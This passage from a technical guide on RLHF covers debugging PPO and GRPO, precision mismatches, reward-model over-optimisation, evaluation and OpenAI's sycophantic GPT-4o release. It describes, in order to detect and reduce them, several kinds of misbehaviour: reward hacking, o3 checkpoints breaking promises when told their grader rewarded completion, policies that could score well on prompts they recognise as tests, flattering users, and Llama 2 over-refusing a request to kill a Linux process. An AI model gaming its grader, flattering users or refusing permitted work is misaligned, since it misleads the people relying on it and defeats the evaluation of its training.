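| Token | prompt | prompt | Practise | tonight | EOS | padding | padding |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The mask then removes the padding, including the 2.0. Only responses that fill the whole row keep their scores, so if scores are positive, the policy learns to write longer responses. The chart of mean reward looks normal because the code usually calculates the mean before placing the scores.

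The mask can also be off by one. A language model's output at one position predicts the *next* token, so the code has to shift the mask along with the tokens. Otherwise, the loss skips the response's first token and includes the first padding token after the response. Another common mistake is including the whole prompt in the loss, which adds gradient for text the policy didn't write.

In GRPO, a group with identical rewards has a standard deviation of zero, and dividing by it gives NaN. Lambert's code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, so these groups get an advantage of zero. An empty response also gives NaN when the code divides by its length.

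Printing a table like the one above, with a column for advantages, reveals most of these errors. The batch should include a short response, a long one and one that never finished.

Number formats can also stop learning without a warning. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, can't represent anything between 1 and about 1.0078. A typical update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ changes a weight by about 0.000001, so a weight of 1.0 stored in BF16 rounds back to 1.0 after every update. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reports that a run with BF16 weights failed at this learning rate but worked at 10⁻⁵. The lower rate also worked when the optimiser kept a 32-bit copy of the weights.

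### A poor value model at the start

If the value model's first predictions are far off, PPO's advantages are mostly error. The value loss is hard to judge on its own because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Explained variance is easier to interpret:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{return} - \text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{return})}$$

If the returns have a variance of 1.0 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.7, the explained variance is 0.3. A negative value means that predicting the same number every time would do better. Zheng and colleagues recommend training the value model alone before the first policy update. A team that does this can continue until the explained variance is clearly positive and has levelled off.

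Clipping the value model's predictions can make it much slower to learn the true returns. Huang and colleagues limit changes in its predictions to 0.2 per batch. If the model starts by predicting 0 and the true return is 5, it needs roughly 25 batches to reach 5, even with perfect data. It makes sense to leave value clipping off until the policy starts training, or to set the limit according to the scale of the rewards.

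### Noisy gradients and too many updates

Each batch contains a random sample of responses, so its gradient only estimates the direction that would improve the policy. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning needs much larger batches than supervised training. In OpenAI's project on the video game Dota 2, larger batches kept helping until they contained millions of game steps. Lambert also cites a 2026 study by Beukman and colleagues, which found that noisy loss estimates often cause PPO's plateaus and that only more samples resolve them.

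To measure the noise, a team can compute the gradient separately on two halves of a batch. If *S* is the squared size of the true gradient, *V* is the variance from a single response and each half has *n* responses, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is roughly

$$\frac{S}{S + V/n}$$

If each half has 256 responses and the similarity averages 0.1 over several batches, then *V*/*n* is nine times *S*, and the noise would match the signal only in a batch of about 2,300 responses. A batch of 512 may still work, but progress will be slow and uneven. If memory is limited, the code can add up gradients from several small batches before each update.

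Making more updates on the same responses doesn't solve this, because those responses gradually stop representing the policy. The number of updates per batch is the number of passes over it times the number of minibatches. Huang and colleagues make four updates per batch, and the OpenRLHF run described earlier makes eight.

The clip fraction should be plotted separately for each update. If it goes 0%, 6%, 15%, 28%, the policy is changing at a reasonable pace. If it goes 0%, 20%, 45%, 60%, the last update uses responses that the policy has largely moved away from, although the average of 31% looks almost normal. In the second case, fewer passes or a lower learning rate should help.

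### When generation and training software disagree

Most large runs use one program to write responses quickly, such as vLLM, and another to train the model, such as PyTorch's FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some tokens got a probability of 1 from one program and 0 from the other. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because a tiny rounding difference can change which parts the model uses.

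Suppose the generator gives a token in the warm reply a probability of 0.50, and the trainer gives it 0.64. If the code stores the generator's 0.50 as the old probability, the PPO ratio is already 1.28 before any update. When the advantage is positive and the clip range is 0.2, the token's gradient is zero, so the policy can't learn from it.

Hugging Face tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that was rewarded only for writing less. When both programs used BF16, the average response shrank from 109 tokens to 20 within 100 steps. When the trainer used 32-bit precision and the generator still used BF16, training failed and the average stayed near 100 tokens. At the third step, when the policy had barely changed, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens in the failed run and 1.0% in the successful one. Effectively turning off clipping made the failed setup work, which is strong evidence that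 clipping caused the failure. The 13.5% figure is well inside Lambert's healthy range.

Many programs avoid this by having the trainer recalculate the old probability. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, so the usual check before the first update passes, but the responses still came from slightly different probabilities. Truncated importance sampling corrects for that by weighting each token's PPO loss:

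$$\mathcal{L}_t = \min\left(\frac{p_t^{\text{trainer}}}{p_t^{\text{generator}}},\; C\right) \times \mathcal{L}_t^{\text{PPO}}$$

Both probabilities come from the weights that wrote the response. In the example, the token appears in 50 of every 100 samples, and a weight of 1.28 makes those 50 count as 64, as often as the trainer expects the token. The cap *C* prevents one token from dominating the update:

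| Generator | Trainer | Uncapped weight | Weight with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 3 |

The second row resembles a case in *LongCat-Next* (2026), which found that a single token like this could trigger a collapse even when the average gap in the rest of the response was around 0.001. *LongCat-Next* filtered out samples with large gaps instead of reweighting them. A team should therefore log the largest gap in each batch as well as the average.

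Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, also describes logging the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so the batch is worth about 57% of an equally weighted one. Swift can record these figures without changing the training.

### Which corrections have worked

Correcting each token separately ignores how small gaps build up over a response. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher on every one of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about 145. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) therefore proposes a correction that uses the whole-response ratio and discards responses whose ratio is too large.

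In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these corrections with switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 spaces numbers near 1 eight times more finely, and the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with it. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Since the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training method should eventually enable it to solve nearly all of them.

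| Format and method | Highest training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% to 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, truncated weights for each token | 82% to 88% | Collapsed later |
| BF16, discarding whole responses | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 in both programs | 99% | Stable |

The ranges cover two training libraries. The mismatch grew before runs collapsed, so it can serve as an early warning. FP16's disadvantage is its narrow range: its largest value is about 65,500, and very small gradients round to zero unless the software first multiplies the loss by a large number. Standard libraries do this automatically, but Qi and colleagues expect that very large models may need extra engineering.

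*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. It introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM, using one update per batch so that PPO's clipping can't affect the result. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run's reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

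In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch stayed almost flat, so a team monitoring only that figure would have missed the problem. This divergence measures movement within a step, unlike the divergence from the reference model. Truncating the weights and also rejecting badly mismatched responses kept the reward close to VeXact's, which fits Qi and colleagues' result that truncated weights alone weren't enough.

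A lower learning rate may help too. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training and proposes controlling it with a learning-rate schedule.

None of the experiments by Qi and colleagues, Hugging Face or the VeXact team used a learned reward model. Hugging Face's reward was a formula for length, and the other two trained on mathematics with checkable answers. The mismatch arises before any response gets a score, so it can affect RLHF as well. But it builds up with length, and typical chat replies are much shorter than the 8,000 tokens of reasoning these experiments allowed, so it may do less damage in RLHF.

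By default, Hugging Face recommends using BF16 in both programs and keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. This is a reasonable starting point, but Hugging Face tested it for only 100 steps, and some of Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs collapsed after roughly 150 or 600 steps. If the largest gap grows during a long run, the team should try FP16 or add both corrections.

### Asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the generator and trainer take turns, so each sits idle while the other runs. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate processors. This uses the hardware better, but the policy trains on responses from a version of itself that is one or more steps old. Lambert considers slight staleness usually fine, and Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs also stayed stable with a suitable KL penalty.

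According to its documentation, verl, a widely used training library, handles stale responses by using probabilities from three policies: the one that wrote the response, the one at the start of the update and the current one. A weight corrects for the difference between the first two sets of probabilities, and clipping limits the change from the second to the third. The weight also corrects for software mismatch.

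Staleness and software mismatch need separate checks. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more than importance weights when GRPO trains on older responses. The VeXact paper cites work by Marek and Ryabinin in which clipping helped with staleness but not with numerical mismatch. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), asynchronous updates can increase the mismatch.

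To separate the effects of software and delay, a team can measure the gap in probabilities first with no delay, when only the software can cause it, then with a delay of one step, and then with longer delays. If the gap jumps after a weight transfer, the generator may still be using the old weights. Comparing a few weights in both programs will show whether the transfer worked.

### A debugging order

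Starting with a tiny model and a reward whose best policy is obvious takes the least compute. Hugging Face uses the negative of the response's length as the reward, so the best policy is to produce the EOS token immediately. Responses should lose most of their length within 100 steps. If they don't, the reward model can't be the cause, because this test doesn't use one. The test needs only a small KL penalty or none, since the penalty would discourage such a large change in the policy.

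The next test uses the real reward model on a small, fixed set of perhaps eight prompts, with fresh responses at every step. The policy should soon score well above the SFT model on these prompts. If it doesn't, that suggests a fault in the connection between the reward model and the trainer, such as a wrong chat template or a misplaced score. The resulting policy is useless outside this test. A variation reuses one stored batch of responses for a few updates and checks that tokens with positive advantages become more likely.

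Qi and colleagues' set of solvable problems suggests a further test for RLHF. The team can select a few hundred prompts where the best of 16 SFT responses scores clearly higher than the average, so the policy has room to improve. During training, the policy's average score on these prompts should move towards the best-of-16 score.

The full-sized model is worth using only after that, and for a short run at first. The team should start with synchronous training, one update per batch and the same numerical precision everywhere, then add minibatches, repeated passes, asynchronous generation and lower-precision generation one at a time. If a run fails after one of these changes, the team can check that change first.

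### Restarting after a collapse

A collapsed policy's new responses are nearly all bad, so they rarely provide useful training data. The team has to return to an earlier checkpoint, preferably one from before the first warning sign rather than just before the reward fell. It has to do this even if the reward rebounds. In the GRPO run with the mismatch, the reward partly recovered from 0.40, then fell to almost zero after about 1,665 steps.

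A useful checkpoint contains the policy, the value model, both optimisers' states, the current β and the position in the prompt dataset. With Adam and 32-bit weights, this takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 168 GB for a policy and value model of 7 billion parameters each. Saving every 50 steps and deleting most old copies keeps storage manageable. If the optimiser's state is missing, the learning rate has to be warmed up again.

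When a run starts from a later checkpoint, the reference model must still be the original SFT model. Some scripts copy the reference from the starting checkpoint instead. If that checkpoint is already 8 nats away from the SFT model, the KL chart restarts at zero and the policy can move much farther from the SFT model than intended.

Before changing anything, the team can replay the steps leading to the collapse. If the run fails on the same batch, that batch may contain a malformed prompt or an extreme score. If it fails somewhere else, the settings or software are more likely causes. The team should then change one thing at a time, starting with the problem found by the first abnormal check. Lowering the learning rate often delays a collapse without removing its cause, so the new run has to continue well past the point where the old one failed.

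### Differences between random seeds

The random seed affects the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples, and small early differences can grow. Huang and colleagues did four runs with 1-billion-parameter models and a learned reward model. Two of them reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Those two runs over-optimised the reward rather than collapsing, but they show that identical settings can lead to very different policies.

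One successful run is weak evidence that a setup is stable. If a quarter of runs fail, four runs in a row will all succeed 32% of the time. Repeating a run with the same seed isn't a proper test of stability either, and may not even reproduce the original run, because changes in batch size can alter how the software rounds numbers.

Seeds also matter when comparing settings. Suppose the final win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be luck. With four seeds per setting, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the same improvement is much more convincing. The evaluation also needs enough prompts. *What Broke & Why* reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500.

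If four full runs cost too much, a team can choose the settings by running a smaller model with several seeds, then run the large model once or twice. The large model may still behave differently, so its early metrics are worth watching closely.

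## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation of the reward model

A training run can be stable and still produce a worse model. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates sympathy. At first, training replaces blunt replies to the presentation prompt with warm ones, and people like the change. Later, the replies gain a second and third paragraph of reassurance, which replace the practice plan. The reward rises throughout, the KL divergence climbs gradually and nothing crashes. Only a judgement that doesn't come from the reward model can show that the replies were better a few hundred steps ago.

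### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking this with human labellers would take many labels at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each. Because the gold model defined quality, they could measure it at every stage without collecting human labels.

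The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into the gain. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Both values depend on the method and the reward model. The curves peak at

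$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For illustration, take α = 0.7 and β = 0.14 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = 4.5, or 20 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
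|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 20 | – | 0.90 |
| 50 | – | 0.77 |
| 100 | – | 0.39 |

In the experiments, the smaller model's own score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*. Between 20 and 100 nats, that score would more than double, while quality in this example would fall by more than half.

The best-of-n curve is unusually well supported, because the researchers chose its form from results with *n* up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results with *n* up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

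Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. If the reward model's score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly favour responses that scored too high by chance. True quality would then rise less than the score, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could reach a higher KL divergence before quality fell. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence, which is some evidence against Lambert's suggestion that larger policies reduce over-optimisation.

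The gold model is also learned and probably shares some errors with the smaller reward models. It gives high scores to outputs that exploit those shared errors, so people might notice a decline in quality sooner than the curves suggest.

The two over-optimised runs by Huang and colleagues show the effect with a reward model trained on human labels. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85 nats. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, but their total reward was still higher than that of the other runs. They won under 20% of comparisons against human-written summaries, while the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80%. A language model judged these comparisons, but the failure is obvious from the summaries, which had degenerated into whole sentences with no spaces between the words. Both runs also used the same weak reward model,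 which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

### Signs that a run has passed its peak

A team has to measure quality as the run goes on, because a curve fitted to a few human evaluations can't reliably predict the peak. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a win rate against the SFT model into a score gap, which can serve as the gold score for the fit. Suppose people prefer the policy in 60% of comparisons at 4 nats and in 65% at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve through those points peaks at about 190 nats. If the second win rate were 62%, the peak would be at 18 nats. A test with 400 pairs has a margin of error of nearly five points, so it can't distinguish these cases.

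Scoring the policy with a second reward model is an easy way to monitor over-optimisation. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. It used one to train the policy and the other only to score it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

This test can miss errors that both reward models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the same language model with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when one picked the best of many responses, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choice much higher than those from other runs. If possible, a monitor should therefore come from a different pretrained model.

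Simple counts can also reveal over-optimisation. In the same experiments, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in a dialogue dataset, but in roughly half of the policy's responses after RLHF. A team can log how often its policy's responses contain lists, flattery or apologies and compare those rates with the rates in the chosen responses in its own data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The paper also finds that the policy's internal representations differ between over-optimised and normal responses. This difference might allow automatic detection, but the paper illustrates it with only eight responses of each kind.

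### A KL limit and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy moves, with a KL penalty or early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the trained reward model's score but not real quality, which widened the gap between the two.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found more benefit from the KL penalty in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, and raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate against the SFT model. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a run with a higher penalty may have moved less far from the SFT model by the time it ended. Fu and colleagues also cite Kwa and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's rare errors are extremely large.

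The right limit depends partly on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the improvement in true quality:

$$\text{improvement} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL limit in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term in the brackets sets the bound. If *p* is 0.1 and *M* is 10,000, the second term is 7.6, so raising *K* above 7.6 adds risk without raising the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the bound by 14%.

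To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so these values are not suitable as a KL limit for PPO. The slow growth is still a good reason to doubt that more labels of the same kind will fix over-optimisation.

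When to stop training also varies between models. In a second set of PPO runs without reward shaping, Fu and colleagues found that Gemma2-2B's win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps. Gemma2-9B began to deteriorate after 1,500 steps and collapsed after about 2,600, while Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse. A team therefore needs frequent checkpoints and an independent score for each. The KL limit with early stopping should come first because it requires few extra resources and most of the other remedies work alongside it.

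### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores can keep a policy from exploiting one model's error. Here five reward models score two replies to the presentation prompt:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with a practice plan | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Four paragraphs of sympathy | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

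The mean still favours the bad reply because of a single wild score. The other two rules penalise disagreement and favour the good one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with a gold reward model and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs. With PPO, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation with a small KL coefficient of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. In best-of-n sampling with the noisy labels, the mean alone did not prevent over-optimisation.

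Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. When best-of-n sampling chose summaries, the win rate against the SFT model was 85.3% with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. However, all five could make the same error. The rise in lists also happened with the combined reward, and summaries became twice as long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains in theory why adding reward models averages out their independent errors, but the policy converges on the biased preference if they share a bias.

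Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most teams. A cheaper design puts several heads on one reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads gave gold scores similar to those from three separate models. The heads share nearly all their weights, though, so they probably share many errors. Reward models built on different public base models are a better choice if the team can afford to run them.

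Scores from different reward models also need a common zero point before a team combines them, because otherwise the lowest or median score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each preference pair towards zero.

### Bounded rewards

Another approach is to make very high scores worth little more than high ones. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from the SFT model, then apply the logistic function:

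$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reply beats the reference. A 3-point lead gives 0.95 and a 6-point lead gives 0.998, so the policy gains almost nothing by doubling a large lead.

The team compared this with other methods on Gemma2-2B after one pass through the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each method's responses against those of the SFT model, and the win rates below are adjusted for length. The SFT model's responses had an average length of 899.

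| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Normalising with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Separate heads for length and quality | 0% | 3,672 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
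| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logistic function of the centred score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also bounds the reward, so its failure is surprising. It probably fails because the running mean rises during training, which raises the bounds. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce over-optimisation.

These differences overstate what a careful team would gain. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, so little else constrained the policy, and each result comes from the end of the run, not the best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little for the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The shaped reward levels off during that period, which gives the team a signal to stop.

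The benefit was smaller with GRPO. The researchers suspect that bounded rewards help PPO partly by making the value model's targets easier to learn. Bounding rewards also doesn't stop GRPO from making full-sized updates based on unreliable score differences. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty.

A team that adopts a bounded reward has to choose a new KL coefficient, because at a KL divergence of 20 nats, a coefficient of 0.05 would produce a penalty as large as the entire range of the new reward.

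### Length control

Policies most often exploit length, and controlling for it in the evaluation is better supported by evidence than trying to remove it from the reward. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the reward model with separate heads for length and quality led to the longest responses, even though it was meant to prevent long ones.

Huang and colleagues' PPO models wrote longer summaries than their SFT models, so length alone could have explained the higher win rate. When Huang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing summaries with a similar length relative to the human-written one, PPO still won at every length. PPO had therefore done more than lengthen the summaries, although its win rate also rose with length. A team should report the win rate among pairs of similar length alongside the overall one.

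### Fresh labels on current outputs

The other remedies limit how much damage a flawed reward model can do. Labels on the current policy's responses can correct the flaws themselves. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If a team splits the distance *d* into *k* equal stretches and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score becomes

$$R = d\big(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\big)$$

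With the earlier coefficients, one stretch of *d* = 10 gives a gold score of 0.39, while four stretches of 2.5 give 0.79 each, or 3.17 in total. That total is almost certainly too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. Anthropic's reward model ranked responses from RLHF policies less accurately than those from its initial model. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the stretches become very short.

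There is less direct evidence for collecting fresh labels than for the other remedies. The best evidence is Anthropic's comparison of initial and mixed data, which didn't isolate the effect of newer responses. Still, fresh labels are the only remedy here that provides new information for training the reward model about what people think of the policy's latest behaviour.

### When a policy learns about its grader

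A policy can exploit a reward model without having any concept of a reward model. If sympathetic responses score well, training makes them more common. A more capable model might instead learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3.

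The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership more often on average, though the trend varied between tests.

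The run differed from standard RLHF because it aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker. The results therefore don't show how strongly a reward model for chat would produce the same effect. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises.

Gao and colleagues warn that their over-optimisation curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. A policy that can predict what a grader wants could also do well on any prompt it identifies as a test, so some evaluation prompts should look like ordinary use and not mention scoring.

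### Blind human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging the finished system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The most direct of these is a blind comparison between the new policy and the SFT model or the current product. It should use prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy saw in training.

The number of comparisons depends on how small an improvement the team wants to detect. To distinguish a true win rate *p* from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team needs about

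$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $19,600 |
| 55% | 780 | $3,120 |
| 60% | 190 | $760 |
| 65% | 85 | $340 |

Each comparison should use a different prompt, because several votes on one prompt add less information. If annotators mark 26% of pairs as ties and the team drops those pairs, it needs to collect about 1,050 pairs to end up with 780.

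When a team tests many checkpoints and picks the one with the highest win rate, that win rate is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the team tests each on 256 prompts, the size of Fu and colleagues' test set. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will be nearly 5 points too high on average. The team therefore has to measure the chosen checkpoint's win rate on a separate set of prompts.

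A language model can judge the intermediate checkpoints cheaply if it is independent of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges, and measured less over-optimisation with the one trained on the same preference data as their reward models than with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data.

Even an independent judge needs checking against human judgements. In Fu et al., two authors each judged 200 comparisons and preferred the policy's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. GPT-5-nano agreed with each author on about 75% of pairs, and the two authors agreed with each other on 78%. But all the policy responses came from runs with the bounded reward, so the check is weak evidence that the judge would notice a badly over-optimised policy. A team can test this by including responses from a late checkpoint that it suspects is over-optimised.

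### Benchmark noise and regression tests

Benchmarks show whether RLHF has damaged skills that the preference comparisons don't cover, but their scores vary even when the model doesn't change. A small benchmark has a wide margin of error, and random sampling adds variation between runs on the same questions. A team can measure the sampling variation by testing one checkpoint five times. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a drop of 2 points between two single runs isn't yet a reason to reject a policy. Averaging several runs reduces the sampling variation, but the uncertainty from a small benchmark remains unless the team adds more questions.

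A regression test checks whether the new policy fails on prompts that the old one handled well. Both models answer the same prompts, so the team can count how many results change in each direction. Suppose that out of 500 prompts, 20 go from pass to fail and 8 go from fail to pass. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the difference would have a standard deviation of √28, or about 5.3. The net loss of 12 is more than twice that, so it probably isn't chance, although a drop of 2.4 points in the overall pass rate is easy to dismiss.

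The test set should include every failure that users or testers have already found. For example, Lambert describes Llama 2's chat model refusing a request for help to "kill" a Linux process, as though it involved harming a living thing. Lambert blames the safety guidelines behind the training data more than RLHF itself, but a regression test is useful whatever the cause because it checks only the model's response. The test set should also cover disagreement with the user, confident false claims and requests for reassurance about a bad plan.

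### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that a model can pass most of its tests and still be a mistake to release. The update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. Its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

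The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

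| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

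The experts' concern was vague. They hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive metrics over their impression and released the update, but later wrote that doing so "was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

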